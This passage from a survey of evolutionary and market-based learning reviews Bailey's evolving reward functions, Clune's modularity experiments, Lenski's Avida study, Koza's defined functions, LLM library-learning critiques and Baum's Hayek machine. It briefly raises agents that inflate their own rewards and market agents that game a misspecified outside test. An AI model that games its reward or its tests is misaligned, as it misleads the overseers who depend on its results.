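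Hidden differences can matter later, even if a designer who cares only about performance may not mind them as long as the learning works. *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992) traces the history of one population in a simulated ecosystem, where births and deaths followed from the organisms' own decisions. The paper attributes the population's long survival partly to the Baldwin effect, and its extinction partly to shielding, in which one well-adapted part of an organism protects a fault in another part from selection.

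### Inheriting what a parent learned

*Eco-evolutionary dynamics of non-episodic neuroevolution in large multi-agent environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023) describes foraging agents in a grid world without a scorer. Each agent's network has a memory cell, so the agent can adapt to what it has seen, but the network's weights stay fixed for life. Offspring inherit only those weights, with random noise added. Selection therefore acts on how well an agent adapts, and each newborn has to learn about its surroundings for itself.

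Software can also pass on learned weights. In population-based training, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, many networks train in parallel with different settings, such as how large a correction to make after each error. Periodically, a network that has fallen behind copies the weights and settings of a better one, changes the settings slightly and continues training. The population thus keeps its best training so far while searching for good settings.

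In Hinton and Nowlan's model, writing learned settings back into the genes would let the first successful organism pass on 20 correct alleles immediately, without 2,000 generations of weak selection. Animals can't do this because, as Hinton and Nowlan point out, the organism would have to work backwards from a learned trait to the genes that would have produced it. A network avoids this problem because learning changes the same numbers that its offspring receive.

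Inheriting learned weights can be a disadvantage when the environment changes quickly, as it was in simulations cited by Paenke and colleagues. A newborn that starts with its parent's habits has to unlearn the ones that no longer work. Population-based training can also discard a network that is learning slowly but would have ended up ahead, because it selects networks by their performance at the moment of copying.

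Culture is a third kind of inheritance. Agents pass on skills, written instructions or demonstrations, and newcomers learn from them without inheriting anyone's genes or weights. Even agents with quite different networks can use the same text, and an agent built on a language model can inherit its parent's prompt.

Culture can spread a solution quickly while weakening selection for inborn ability. If the first successful organism in Hinton and Nowlan's model left a note of the 20 correct settings, any reader without a wrong allele would succeed on its first trial and score 19.98, whether it had one learnable gene or 20. The good combination would spread at once, but the slope in the table would disappear, because an organism born with the whole solution would have an advantage of only 0.1% over one that had to look everything up. If a later generation lost the note, an organism with 13 learnable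 genes would have an 11% chance of rediscovering the solution. Mills and Watson mention a similar simulation in which abundant sharing of behaviours weakened selection for the ability to manage without sharing.

### Evolved reward functions

A learning agent needs a signal of how well it is doing. For most artificial agents, this comes from a reward function, a rule that a designer writes. Learning makes an agent better at whatever the function rewards, but selection depends on how many copies the agent leaves. If the rewarded behaviour reduces that number, a population can die out by getting better at it. One remedy is to make the reward function inheritable.

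Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, tested this on simulated creatures called Ents. They live for up to about 200 seconds in a 3D world, where they eat plants, reproduce and die, and the world never resets during an experiment. An Ent's reward at each moment is

$$R = \theta_{\text{food}}\, f + \theta_{\text{young}}\, b + \theta_{\text{pain}}\, p + \sum_{j=1}^{4} \theta_j\, \Delta C_j ,$$

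where $f$ is the food it has eaten, $b$ the number of offspring it has produced, $p$ the pain it has suffered and $\Delta C_j$ the change in its holdings of four "currencies". One of these is coins, which are useless. The coefficients $\theta$ set how much each thing counts. At first, a unit of food and a coin were each worth 0.3 and an offspring was worth 1, while an early death cost 1.

The coefficients, apart from the one for pain, change down the maternal line:

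1. A newborn inherits its mother's coefficients, together with a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by a given age.
2. During its life, it adds up the reward it receives from each source.
3. If it becomes a mother, it compares these totals with the expectations for its age. Where it has received more than expected, it passes on a slightly higher coefficient and a higher expectation, and where it has received less, it lowers both.

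Bailey trained the Ents to collect coins, then added large numbers of coins to their world. A steady supply of 30 coins every 10 seconds did no harm, but at 50 or more the population always died out, because the Ents spent too much time collecting and too little eating and reproducing. In the main experiment the supply started at 10 and kept rising, reaching 150 halfway through the 20,000-second run. Bailey compared populations that differed in whether their genes (which governed traits such as body size and lifespan), learned policy or rewards could change.

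| What could change | Runs that survived | Mean time to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 5,020 s |
| Genes | 0 of 10 | 3,920 s |
| Policy | 0 of 10 | 7,925 s |
| Policy and genes | 0 of 10 | 5,940 s |
| Policy and rewards | 10 of 12 | – |
| Policy, rewards and genes | 0 of 12 | 7,340 s |

Learning under fixed rewards delayed extinction but did not prevent it. The Ents could in principle have survived under those rewards, since collecting fewer coins would have let them avoid the penalty for early death and earn more from offspring, but Bailey notes that they died out before discovering this. In the populations that could also change their rewards, the value of a coin fell from 0.3 to about 0.04, while the values of food and offspring stayed close to where they started. These Ents still picked up nearby coins but no longer abandoned food or mates for them.

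The coin reward fell because Ents that collected many coins had fewer offspring on average than those that collected few, so low coin rewards spread. The inheritance rule alone should have raised the reward when coins were abundant, because a mother that finds more coins than expected passes on a higher coin reward. The reward did rise in some lineages.

Populations whose genes could also evolve died out at this speed. With a slower increase in coins, 9 of 12 such populations survived. The Ents became smaller and shorter-lived but far more numerous, and eventually collected almost every coin without dying out.

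The experiment is good evidence that changing the rewards saved the population, but weaker evidence for this particular way of changing them. Bailey did not test coefficients that mutated at random, which selection might also have improved. The rule may also exaggerate trends, because it compares total reward rather than the number of coins. A daughter that inherits a lower coin reward receives less reward from the same number of coins, so she may fall short of the expectation she inherited and lower the coin reward again.

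Individual Ents also did not learn to follow their own rewards. They all shared one policy, trained on everyone's experience, and Bailey's list of what an Ent can observe does not include its own coefficients. Two Ents in the same situation would therefore act alike, even if they valued coins differently. A lineage's rewards could affect behaviour only by shifting the training of the whole population, which Bailey compares to a majority vote.

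In other runs, coins actually helped or harmed the agents. When coins acted as vitamins, adding energy and making reproduction more likely, their reward rose to the maximum of 1 in all 12 runs, and the reward for food dropped sharply. When coins were mildly poisonous, 9 of 12 populations survived, with a coin reward of about 0.01. No population survived a stronger poison. Bailey attributes those extinctions to how fast the supply rose, but the stronger poison coincided with the faster increase, so either could be responsible.

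Agents that can change their own rewards might also raise them just to receive more reward. Bailey found no systematic rise under constant conditions and suggests that the need to survive may limit this behaviour.

Finally, Bailey introduced coins to Ents that had never seen them, with the coin reward set almost to zero. The Ents continued to ignore useless coins but learned to collect vitamins. Even in this test, the reward function already included a term for coins. The method can change how much a listed item is worth, but it cannot add a reward for an item the designer left out.

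## When does selection favour reusable parts?

Selection favours a reusable part when each use benefits the agent, either because the part helps with several tasks or because calling it again takes fewer resources than rebuilding it. Agents selected only for their score on one task often end up with tangled solutions, in which most parts depend on most of the others.

*The evolutionary origins of modularity* (Clune, Mouret and Lipson, 2013) uses a task in which a small neural network sees eight pixels, half on the left and half on the right, each of them on or off. Certain patterns in each half count as an object, and the network has to answer whether both halves contain one. An engineer would build a left detector, a right detector and a final step that combines them. This design is modular: it has clusters of nodes with many connections inside the clusters and few between them. But a network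 that mixes all eight pixels from the first layer onwards can also answer correctly for all 256 patterns, so selection for correct answers favours neither design. Clune and colleagues used a separate search algorithm to look for the best network at every combination of modularity and wiring cost. They found perfect networks across the whole range of combinations, many of them heavily wired and not modular.

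*Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* reports that in simulations with a constant goal, an initially modular network rapidly evolves connections that reduce its modularity but raise its fitness. While a network still makes errors, a new link between its left and right halves that corrects an error will tend to spread, even if it makes the network less modular.

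### A cost for connections

Clune and colleagues tested whether selecting for less wiring would change this. In 50 runs, selection was based only on correct answers. In another 50, it also favoured less wiring, measured by the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections, but this second objective counted only 25% of the time. Each run had 1,000 networks and lasted 25,000 generations. The networks did not learn during their lives.

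The modularity index $Q$ is the share of connections that lie inside modules minus the share expected in a random network with the same number of connections. For example, a network that splits into two equal halves with no connections between them scores 0.5 on that split.

| | Performance only | Performance and wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity $Q$ | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
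| Runs with a perfect left detector and a perfect right detector | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Generations to adapt from "both halves" to "either half" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either half" to "both halves" | 222.5 | 12 |

Clune and colleagues suggest that the extra demand improved performance because sparser networks have fewer parameters to tune, and because a mutation inside one module does less damage to the rest of the network.

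The controls are good evidence that the wiring cost caused the rise in modularity. Modularity did not rise when the second objective was a random number. It also did not rise when mutation deleted connections ten times as often as it added them, so a tendency to lose connections is not enough. Basing the cost on the number of connections instead of their length worked about as well, and shuffling the positions of the inputs still gave a $Q$ of 0.35. However, the cost also raised modularity on a task that needs information from all the pixels and has no separate subproblems. A high $Q$ therefore doesn't prove that a network's modules match the parts of its task.

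To measure the adaptation times in the table, the researchers took networks that answered one question perfectly and switched them to the other. Networks that had evolved under a wiring cost still faced it after the switch, so they may have adapted faster because of their structure, the continuing cost or both. Removing the cost at the switch would have separated the two effects.

*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) extended the result to hierarchy, in which modules combine into larger ones. Networks evolved with a connection cost became both modular and hierarchical, while those evolved without one did not become hierarchical even when the task was hierarchical. Hierarchy helped networks adapt even after the analysis controlled for modularity.

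### Goals that share subgoals

In the pixel task, each detector does one job inside one network, so it is a module but has not yet been reused. Reuse begins when the goal changes and the same detectors help meet the new goal.

Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon studied this case in 2005, using the pixel task that Clune and colleagues later borrowed. They evolved simulated networks towards a goal that switched repeatedly between different combinations of the same subgoals, such as "an object on both sides" and "an object on either side". In the control, where the goal stayed constant, the networks were usually not modular. Under the changing goal, networks evolved a module for each subgoal. After each switch, evolution rapidly rewired the connections between the modules without changing the modules themselves.

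The advantage of being easy to rewire depends on how often the goal changes. The adaptation times in the table give a rough estimate. If the goal changes every 20 generations, a population that needs 3 generations for one switch and 12 for the other has a perfect network in 25 of every 40 generations, while a population that needs 65 and 222.5 never has one. If the goal changes only every 5,000 generations, both populations have perfect networks at least 97% of the time, and the advantage almost disappears. Clune and colleagues found that a wiring cost in a constant environment produced about as much modularity as goals that changed at the most effective rate, and more than goals that changed slowly. Combining a wiring cost with changing goals produced the most modularity.

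Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly, which suggests that it does not depend on the details of one simulator. The evidence from nature is less secure. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* reported that the metabolic networks of bacteria from more variable habitats are more modular, but a later paper asked *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*

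When goals share structure, the part that evolution reuses can be a bias in how offspring vary, rather than a module. *Open-ended Neuroevolution*, a textbook chapter, describes a population that had to match a series of symmetrical bit strings. Each genome also carried settings that linked positions in the string, so that one mutation could change several positions together. Evolution gradually favoured links that kept strings symmetrical, and the population found each new target faster.

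Modules may evolve even if goals stay fixed, provided each agent faces several conditions in its lifetime. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* argues that modules arise when a genome must produce a new pattern of gene activity in one situation while preserving an old pattern in another.

### Simpler functions that pay on their own

A part can also be reused within one organism, for a function that did not exist when the part first evolved. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues traced this in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), using digital organisms similar to those Chow and colleagues later studied. Resources did not run out in the 2003 study, so an organism's reward for a function did not depend on how many others performed it.

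An organism could speed up its own execution by performing any of nine logic functions on strings of 32 bits. Its only logic instruction was NAND, which outputs 0 when both inputs are 1 and 1 otherwise. The simplest functions took one NAND operation and doubled an organism's speed. The hardest, EQU, which outputs 1 wherever two strings agree, took at least five and multiplied speed by 32. Every population held 3,600 organisms and descended from a 50-instruction ancestor that could copy itself but performed none of the functions. Each run lasted about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations.

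| Functions that earned a reward | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|
| All nine | 23 of 50 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the others | 124 of 360 (34%) |
| EQU only | 0 of 50 |

The populations in the last row failed to evolve EQU even though they tried more genotypes on average (about 21.5 million) than populations rewarded for all nine functions (12.2 million). Lenski and colleagues conclude that without rewards for the simpler functions, selection did not preserve the foundations on which EQU could build. The populations in the last row also had smaller genomes, which may have left them with less spare material, so the missing rewards could have hindered EQU partly by keeping genomes short.

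No particular simpler function was essential for EQU to evolve. The middle row covers 36 combinations of missing rewards, and EQU evolved at least once under each. The drop from 46% to 34% could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

In one population, Lenski and colleagues took the first organism that performed EQU and replaced each of its 60 instructions in turn with a blank. Thirty-five of the instructions proved necessary for EQU, and 22 of those were also necessary for simpler functions. Twenty-seven of the 35 had evolved since the ancestor, and all but one of these 27 were in place before any organism in the line performed EQU, so the final mutation mostly connected existing parts.

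This kind of reuse often destroys the old function. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that produced EQU also removed at least one function that the parent performed. In the population described above, the mutation just before EQU had disabled the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genotype. When the researchers reversed this mutation in the organism that performed EQU, EQU disappeared, so EQU depended on the harmful mutation in that genome.

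### Storing a part once

Programmers avoid this damage by storing a part under a name and calling it wherever they need it. Suppose a program uses the same six-symbol fragment in four places. Writing it out each time takes 24 symbols, while storing it once and calling it four times takes 6 + 4 = 10, if each call takes one symbol.

In general, let the fragment have $L$ symbols and let the program use it $n$ times. Let a call take $c$ symbols, and let storage add $h$ more for things such as a name and a list of inputs. Storing the fragment saves space when

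$$L + h + nc < nL, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n > \frac{L+h}{L-c} \quad (\text{for } L > c).$$

In the example, $L = 6$, $c = 1$ and $h = 0$, so storing the fragment saves space once it is used twice, taking 8 symbols instead of 12. Storing a fragment for a single use never saves space, because for $n = 1$ the condition becomes $h + c < 0$, which is impossible. In the example, a single use takes 7 symbols instead of 6. If each call takes three symbols (a name and two inputs) and storage adds four, even four uses save only 2 symbols out of 24. The same arithmetic applies to macro-actions (sequences of basic actions that an agent selects as one unit), including those that agents find through auctions.

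Selection favours a shorter program only if being shorter helps it reproduce. A scorer can penalise length directly, as Clune and colleagues penalised wiring. Mutation can also put longer programs at a disadvantage, because they have more symbols that can be damaged. Suppose each symbol has a 1% chance of changing each time an agent reproduces, and any change breaks the program. A 24-symbol program then survives intact in 79% of offspring, and a 10-symbol program in 90%. The shorter program therefore leaves about 1.15 times as many working copies, enough to double its numbers relative to the longer one in five generations. However, a fault in a reused fragment breaks every use of it at once, and a change that helps in one place may do harm in another.

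Storing a fragment for reuse can shorten the search far more than it shortens the program. With an alphabet of ten symbols, there are $10^{24}$ programs of 24 symbols. Suppose the one that works is a six-symbol fragment repeated four times, and some easier task needs only the fragment. A search can find the fragment among a million candidates. With the fragment added as an eleventh symbol, the full solution is one of $11^4$, or 14,641, four-symbol programs. But unless some task rewards the fragment, the search has no basis for selecting it. The populations that received no reward until they evolved EQU were in a similar position.

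#### Automatically defined functions

John Koza let evolving programs create their own reusable parts. In genetic programming, the population consists of computer programs represented as trees, and parents produce offspring by swapping subtrees. In *Genetic programming as a means for programming computers by natural selection*, Koza (1994) gave each program a main branch and two branches that defined functions. Programs could exchange material only between branches of the same kind. Koza chose the number of functions and how many inputs each could take, and evolution determined what the functions computed and whether the main branch called them.

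One of the test tasks was even-4-parity, in which a program has to say whether an even number of its four inputs are true. Koza measured effort by how many programs a researcher has to process for a 99% chance of at least one solution. If a share $P$ of runs with $M$ programs succeed by generation $i$, counting from zero, the effort is

$$I = M\,(i+1)\left\lceil \frac{\log 0.01}{\log(1-P)} \right\rceil .$$

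With defined functions, 91% of runs succeeded by generation 10, so two runs are enough and the effort is 4,000 × 11 × 2 = 88,000 programs. Without defined functions, 35% succeeded by generation 28, so 11 runs are needed and the effort is 1,276,000 programs.

That ratio of more than 14 to 1 probably overstates the benefit of defined functions, because Koza concedes that a population of 4,000 was unlikely to be the best size. With a population of 16,000, the effort without defined functions fell to 384,000 programs, just over four times the 88,000 needed with them. The advantage is clearer on harder versions of the task. For five inputs, 20 runs without defined functions found no solution, while runs with them needed about 144,000 programs for a 99% chance of finding one.

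In one solution for four inputs, the first function had evolved into exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The program calls it six times, four of them inside the second function, which the main branch calls once. The whole program has 45 symbols, compared with 149 for an example that evolved without defined functions. Fitness counted only correct answers, so selection did not directly favour short programs. Defined functions seem to have helped by making correct programs easier to find.

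Koza (1994), in *Scalable learning in genetic programming using automatic function definition*, compared three sizes of another problem. Without defined functions, solutions grew in proportion to the problem's size and the effort of finding them rose very rapidly. Defined functions added a fixed overhead, but solutions hardly grew with the problem and the effort rose only linearly. Koza chose a problem with considerable regularity and symmetry, and parity too consists of one operation repeated many times. On a problem with nothing to repeat, defined functions would add overhead and no benefit. Each run also evolved its functions from scratch, so these experiments demonstrate reuse within a program but not from one problem to another.

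#### Libraries that grow across tasks

*DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system that keeps its parts and uses them on later tasks. It solves tasks by writing short programs, and alternates between one waking phase and two kinds of sleep:

1. While awake, it searches for programs that solve a batch of tasks. A neural network suggests which components are likely to be useful for each task.
2. In the first kind of sleep, it looks through the programs it has found and adds new abstractions to its language.
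3. In the second, it writes "fantasy" programs in the enlarged language, and the network practises recognising which components a task needs.

A larger library gives the search more options at every step, so the recognition network has to improve as the library grows. DreamCoder built up vocabularies for recursive programming, vector algebra and physics in this way. It draws its abstractions from the contents of programs that solve tasks, and it has no population of competing agents.

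Newer systems use language models to write the parts, but the evidence that these systems reuse the parts is poor. In LEGO-Prover, one language model writes formal mathematical proofs with the help of a library of lemmas (small proven statements), and another refines the library. TroVE writes Python programs for word problems. It makes 15 attempts at each problem. Five ignore the library, five create a new function for it and five use an existing function. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined both systems and described the result as a "single-use 'library'".

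*LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) examines LEGO-Prover more closely. It counts a lemma as reused only if the lemma appears in at least two proofs, and compares lemmas that the system retrieved for the Prover with those it did not. Reuse did not differ significantly between the two groups, which suggests that the lemmas were too specific to help with other problems. By the arithmetic above, a lemma that appears in only one proof takes more space to store than it saves. Even if one counts every retrieved lemma as used, some tasks could not have benefited from reuse with the existing library and retriever.

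### How to test for reuse

Removing a part and seeing which abilities disappear is the most direct test of reuse, but a part can be shared without being an abstraction. Three of the 35 instructions that the organism needed for EQU were also necessary for copying itself, so removing them would have been fatal in any case. The test can also miss parts that have backups. One organism appeared to need only 17 instructions for EQU, although the shortest program that Lenski and colleagues could write by hand had 19. Its genome was partly redundant, so removing one instruction at a time did not reveal everything it used. Removing two at a time would find more, but a genome of 60 instructions has 1,770 pairs to test.

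If we measure a part's use by how many agents carry it, we can mistake inheritance for reuse. If the agent with the best eyesight also carries a useless subroutine, its 500 descendants may all inherit it. It is better to count the different problems on which agents run the part and the lineages that adopted it independently. *LLM Library Learning Fails* counts proofs, and distinguishes lemmas that recur word for word from lemmas that recur under the same name. Word-for-word matching misses a part that an agent has slightly adapted, and name matching can treat two different lemmas as one.

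Transfer tests measure usefulness directly, both for agents that evolved on card games, as in Bolouri and colleagues' experiment, and for agents that learned by playing hide-and-seek. The main risk is that the new problems are too similar to the old ones. Clune and colleagues' second question had the same two subproblems as the first, so their networks only had to change how they combined the answers. A failure is also ambiguous, because an agent may have a good part but not recognise where to apply it. For example, LEGO-Prover's retriever might never retrieve a lemma that would have worked for the Prover.

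Some sharing would arise even without selection for the task. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* notes that modules may result from the duplication of genes or subsystems, with no direct advantage. Researchers can measure this background with a second population that has the same mutation rate and number of births but chooses its parents at random. If a part is equally common there, selection for the task does not explain it. In a related comparison, Clune and colleagues found that even among randomly generated networks, those with shorter wiring tended to be more modular. Such comparisons are weaker when removing one kind of selection also changes other things. When only EQU earned a reward, genomes shrank and generations became shorter, so populations compared after equal time had not made equal numbers of attempts.

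### Did competition do the work?

In all these evolutionary experiments, agents compete to leave offspring. But in Koza's, Clune and colleagues', and Kashtan and Alon's experiments, an agent's score depends only on the task and any penalties, as do the rewards in Lenski and colleagues' experiment. A network with perfect answers and a low wiring penalty gets the same score whoever else is in the population. These experiments are therefore evidence for selection on tasks with shared structure, useful intermediate steps or penalties, but they provide little evidence about rivalry.

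Even without rivalry, a population can still help by letting some harmful mutations survive briefly. A single lineage that rejected every harmful mutation would not have taken the step that disabled NAND. In a population of 3,600, two organisms with that mutation could survive just long enough for one to produce EQU.

Experiments in which agents' fitness depends on their opponents give mixed results. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* simulated gene networks of hosts and parasites evolving against each other. Modularity did not increase under any combination of parameters, even in a variant where only half of the relevant genes took part in the contest.

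*Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* is more favourable to rivalry. It added parasites to Avida, the software that Lenski and colleagues had used. A parasite steals a host's processing time by performing the same logic function that the host uses to take up a resource. A host can therefore gain by performing a harder function that no parasite has yet evolved. But the paper measures complexity by how many NAND operations a function needs. The result shows that rivals can favour harder functions, but it doesn't show that they favour shared parts, because an organism could score highly without using any instruction for two purposes.

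*Open-ended Neuroevolution* attributes a gain in evolvability to coevolution in a board game called Nothello, where each network played a random sample of the others. Networks built by evolved rules became better players than networks from a standard method called NEAT, and mutation harmed them less. But this comparison tested two ways of encoding a network, not whether playing rivals differs from playing a fixed opponent. To isolate the effect of rivalry, researchers would have to keep the encoding, subtasks and costs the same, change only whether fitness depends on the other agents, and count how often parts are reused.

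## Can a market among agents build and reward reusable skills?

A market can reward a skill that only sets up later work by other agents, because the next agent to act pays for the position it takes over. In the most successful experiment of this kind, programs that began as random code developed skills they reused on one new puzzle after another. However, they used those skills on only one type of puzzle, and the market stopped working when the researchers relaxed its rules.

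A market addresses the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which agent deserves the reward for a joint result. Suppose ten agents act in turn and the tenth receives the whole reward. Selection then favours agents that act last, and an agent that did the decisive work at step four dies out. Sharing the reward equally would preserve that agent but also reward agents that did nothing. Koza's evolved functions avoided the problem because each function belonged to the program that called it and spread with it.

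### From the bucket brigade to the Hayek machine

In the 1980s John Holland proposed a payment scheme called the bucket brigade. *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) describes how it works. The agents are simple rules called classifiers, each with a condition, a message and a "strength" that serves as its money. On every step, the rules whose conditions match the messages on a shared list bid based on their strength. The highest bidders post their own messages, some of which trigger actions, and pay their bids to the rules that set up their conditions on the previous step. An outside critic rewards the rules that are active when something goes well. A rewarded rule becomes stronger and bids more next time, so the rules before it earn more, and the reward gradually travels back along the chain.

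*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) reports that in practice classifier systems rarely achieved stable chains of more than a few agents. Kwee and colleagues point out that Holland's scheme could create money out of nothing, which may cause inflation. In 1987 Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a system that conserved money, but its agents could still take money from one another and use it in ways that did not help the system as a whole.

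Eric Baum then added strict property rights and named the result Hayek, after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that prices let people coordinate using knowledge no central planner could gather. In *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* (1996), Baum proposed setting an agent's price to a learned estimate of the future reward from using it. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, follow this line of work to 2020, when Chang and colleagues switched to Vickrey auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. Chang and colleagues proved that a Nash equilibrium of such a market produces the best policy for the whole system, but this does not guarantee that evolution will reach such an equilibrium.

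### How the Hayek machine works

In the version that Baum and Durdanovic tested in 2000, called Hayek3, each agent is a program with an amount of money, its wealth. One agent at a time owns the whole world, which means that it alone may act on the puzzle, collect rewards and sell its position. The rules are as follows:

1. **Auction.** Every agent simulates its program on the current state and produces a number, in effect its estimate of what the resulting state is worth. It bids that number, or all its wealth if it has less. The highest bidder wins.
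2. **Payment.** The winner pays its bid to the previous winner and carries out its actions. It keeps any reward from the world and, later, the next winner's bid. The first winner on each puzzle has no predecessor, so its bid leaves the system.
3. **Birth.** An agent with more than ten times the standard starting sum creates a mutated copy of itself and gives the copy that sum out of its own wealth. In return, the child hands over a tenth of its profits plus a small constant.
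4. **Tax.** Each agent pays a tiny amount for every instruction it executes (a millionth of a unit in the published pseudocode), which puts slow programs at a disadvantage.
5. **Removal.** An agent disappears when its wealth falls below its starting sum, and its remaining money returns to its parent.

A hand-written agent called Seed starts the process by creating random programs. New agents start with no money until one of Seed's descendants earns a reward. After that, they start with a sum equal to the largest reward, so that they can afford any sensible bid.

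Suppose agents A, B and C act in turn with bids of 2, 5 and 8, and the world pays 10 after C acts.

| Agent | Pays | Receives | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 from B | 3 |
| B | 5 | 8 from C | 3 |
| C | 8 | 10 from the world | 2 |

The profits add up to 8, which is the reward minus the first bid. This holds for a chain of any length. If $b_t$ is the bid of the agent that acts at step $t$ and $r_t$ is the reward it collects from the world, then

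$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \left(r_t + b_{t+1} - b_t\right) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t - b_1, \qquad b_{n+1} = 0 .$$

The payments between agents cancel out. A makes a profit of 3 even though the reward arrived two steps later and went to C.

Competition changes how the agents divide the reward. Suppose agent D can do the same job as C and bids 9. D earns 1, and B's profit rises from 3 to 4. A rival can now outbid B and still profit, which raises A's profit. If a chain of actions reliably earns 10, all its bids should rise gradually towards 10. Where success is uncertain, early bids should stay lower than late ones.

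One of Hayek's solutions to a sliding-car puzzle followed this pattern. The winning bids were 6.75, 7.37, 9.21, 13.74 and 13.85, and the reward was 13. The same agent made the last two bids, so it paid the 13.85 to itself. It lost 0.74 overall because it had bought the position for 13.74 and received only 13, but it was making a profit on other puzzles.

### Why newcomers should have to help

Baum and Durdanovic argue that a new agent can earn money only by increasing what the world pays the system, as long as every resource has an owner, agents neither create nor destroy money when they pay each other, and agents accept only profitable trades.

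If a newcomer enters and the world's total payment stays the same, the newcomer can gain only what others lose, because money is conserved. It cannot take anything without paying, because everything has an owner, and rational agents will not agree to trade at a loss. The owner of the world can always refuse to sell by outbidding everyone else, which costs it nothing because it pays itself. The newcomer can therefore profit only if the world pays more. Real agents start out far from rational, but those that accept bad trades go broke.

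Agent D, however, is a counterexample to the argument as stated. It earned 1 while the world still paid 10, and both its trades were profitable for everyone who took part. C lost its business but had no right to it. The argument must therefore also assume that existing agents bid as much as a position is worth to them. If C had already been bidding 10, D would have had to do the job better to make a profit. This gap in the argument does little harm, because newcomers like D push prices towards the true values.

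The conditions also apply equally to good and bad sources of income. If the world rewards the wrong thing, agents can follow every market rule and still game the outside test.

Property rights are easy to enforce in a market where the whole world is a single good, but every agent then has to value all of it and only one can act at a time. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a market that splits the world into separate goods, so agents can specialise in a few of them and work in parallel. They leave open how to express standard learning problems in this form.

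### What Hayek learned

The main test was a version of Blocks World, a long-standing benchmark, with four stacks of coloured blocks. One stack is a fixed template. Agents move blocks one at a time among the other three until the colours in stack 1 match the template, then declare that they are done. A perfect copy of a stack of $n$ blocks earns $n$, and anything else earns nothing. Training began with one-block goals, which grew as the success rate rose.

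In the best-performing runs, the programming language included a function, NumCorrect, that counts how many blocks at the bottom of stack 1 match the template. Within a few hundred thousand problems, Hayek solved 100-block goals almost every time. The best run solved almost 90% of 200-block goals in three colours. After about a week of training on a 450 MHz computer, the system solved a new 200-block problem in a few seconds.

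Other methods did far worse in Baum and Durdanovic's experiments. Genetic programming with the same language solved 70% of three-block goals and 30% of four-block goals. A neural network trained by standard reinforcement learning reached eight blocks with NumCorrect, on an easier version of the task that did not require it to signal when it had finished.

The successful populations contained three kinds of agent. Each agent bid roughly $A \times \text{NumCorrect} + B$, where NumCorrect is the count after the agent's own simulated moves, and $A$ and $B$ are nearly constant for a given agent.

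- **Cleaners**, of which there were only a few, take several blocks off stack 1. Their $B$ is positive, so they win when a wrong block near the bottom prevents anyone from raising the count.
- **Stackers**, about a thousand of them, rearrange blocks and put several onto stack 1. Each tries a different sequence, and the one that would raise the count most makes the highest bid.
- **Closers** declare the job done. They bid slightly more than a stacker would for the same count, so they win once every stacker would only make the stack worse.

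These agents meet the definition of specialisation by role, and their move sequences are macro-actions. On a large problem, hundreds of agents act one after another in an order that depends on the problem, and each makes tens of moves. Hayek therefore searches a few hundred useful sequences instead of every possible series of moves. It can still fail if the next block it needs lies under five or ten others and no agent has a sequence that uncovers it.

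The test problems were new random arrangements, so stored answers would not have helped. This is good evidence that the agents reused their skills across problems. But all the problems belonged to one family, and Baum and Durdanovic leave transfer between puzzles, such as from Blocks World to Rubik's cube, for later work.

#### Rediscovering a concept

Baum and Durdanovic also removed NumCorrect to see whether the agents could build it from simpler functions. The full version loops up the two stacks, counting while the colours match and the position is not empty. The agents evolved the loop without the check for empty positions and used it to solve goals of about 50 blocks. Adding the check required a single large change.

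To make that change easier, the researchers added a random node, $R(a,b)$, which runs $a$ half the time and $b$ the other half. A mutation could later replace the node with just $a$ or $b$. A program with a random node earns something between what the two alternatives would earn, so a useful alternative earns money before a mutation makes it permanent. Random variation within a lifetime played a similar role for Mills and Watson's organisms. With the random node, Hayek consistently discovered the exact expression for NumCorrect.

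The discovered loop took hundreds of instructions where the built-in function took one, which slowed the runs by a factor of perhaps 100. After a week, the system consistently solved only 20-block goals.

Even in these runs, Baum and Durdanovic supplied Hayek with functions for looking at, picking up and dropping blocks, a type system that stopped programs from comparing colours with numbers, the easy-to-hard schedule, and the random node itself.

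#### Where progress stopped

Baum and Durdanovic gave Hayek more help with Rubik's cube. Its first language for the task could not express the concept of a "cubie", one of the small cubes that make up the puzzle, so they also tried a language built around cubies, with a function that counted the correct ones. In one set of runs, Hayek learned to solve 80% of cubes scrambled with 20 quarter-turns and 40% of those scrambled with 30. In another, where it earned partial rewards for correct cubies in a fixed order, it got about ten cubies right.

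Every version stopped improving after a few days. As more of the cube is in place, an agent needs a longer sequence of moves to make progress without undoing earlier work, and half of such a sequence makes no progress. A market can pay for each useful step in a chain, but it cannot help agents find a step made of moves that are only useful together.

Results were similar on Rush Hour, a sliding-car puzzle. Hayek solved 15 of the 40 commercial puzzles at least once across all its runs and nine at the same time in its best run, while genetic programming solved none. For this puzzle, the designers had supplied a function that finds the car blocking another car.

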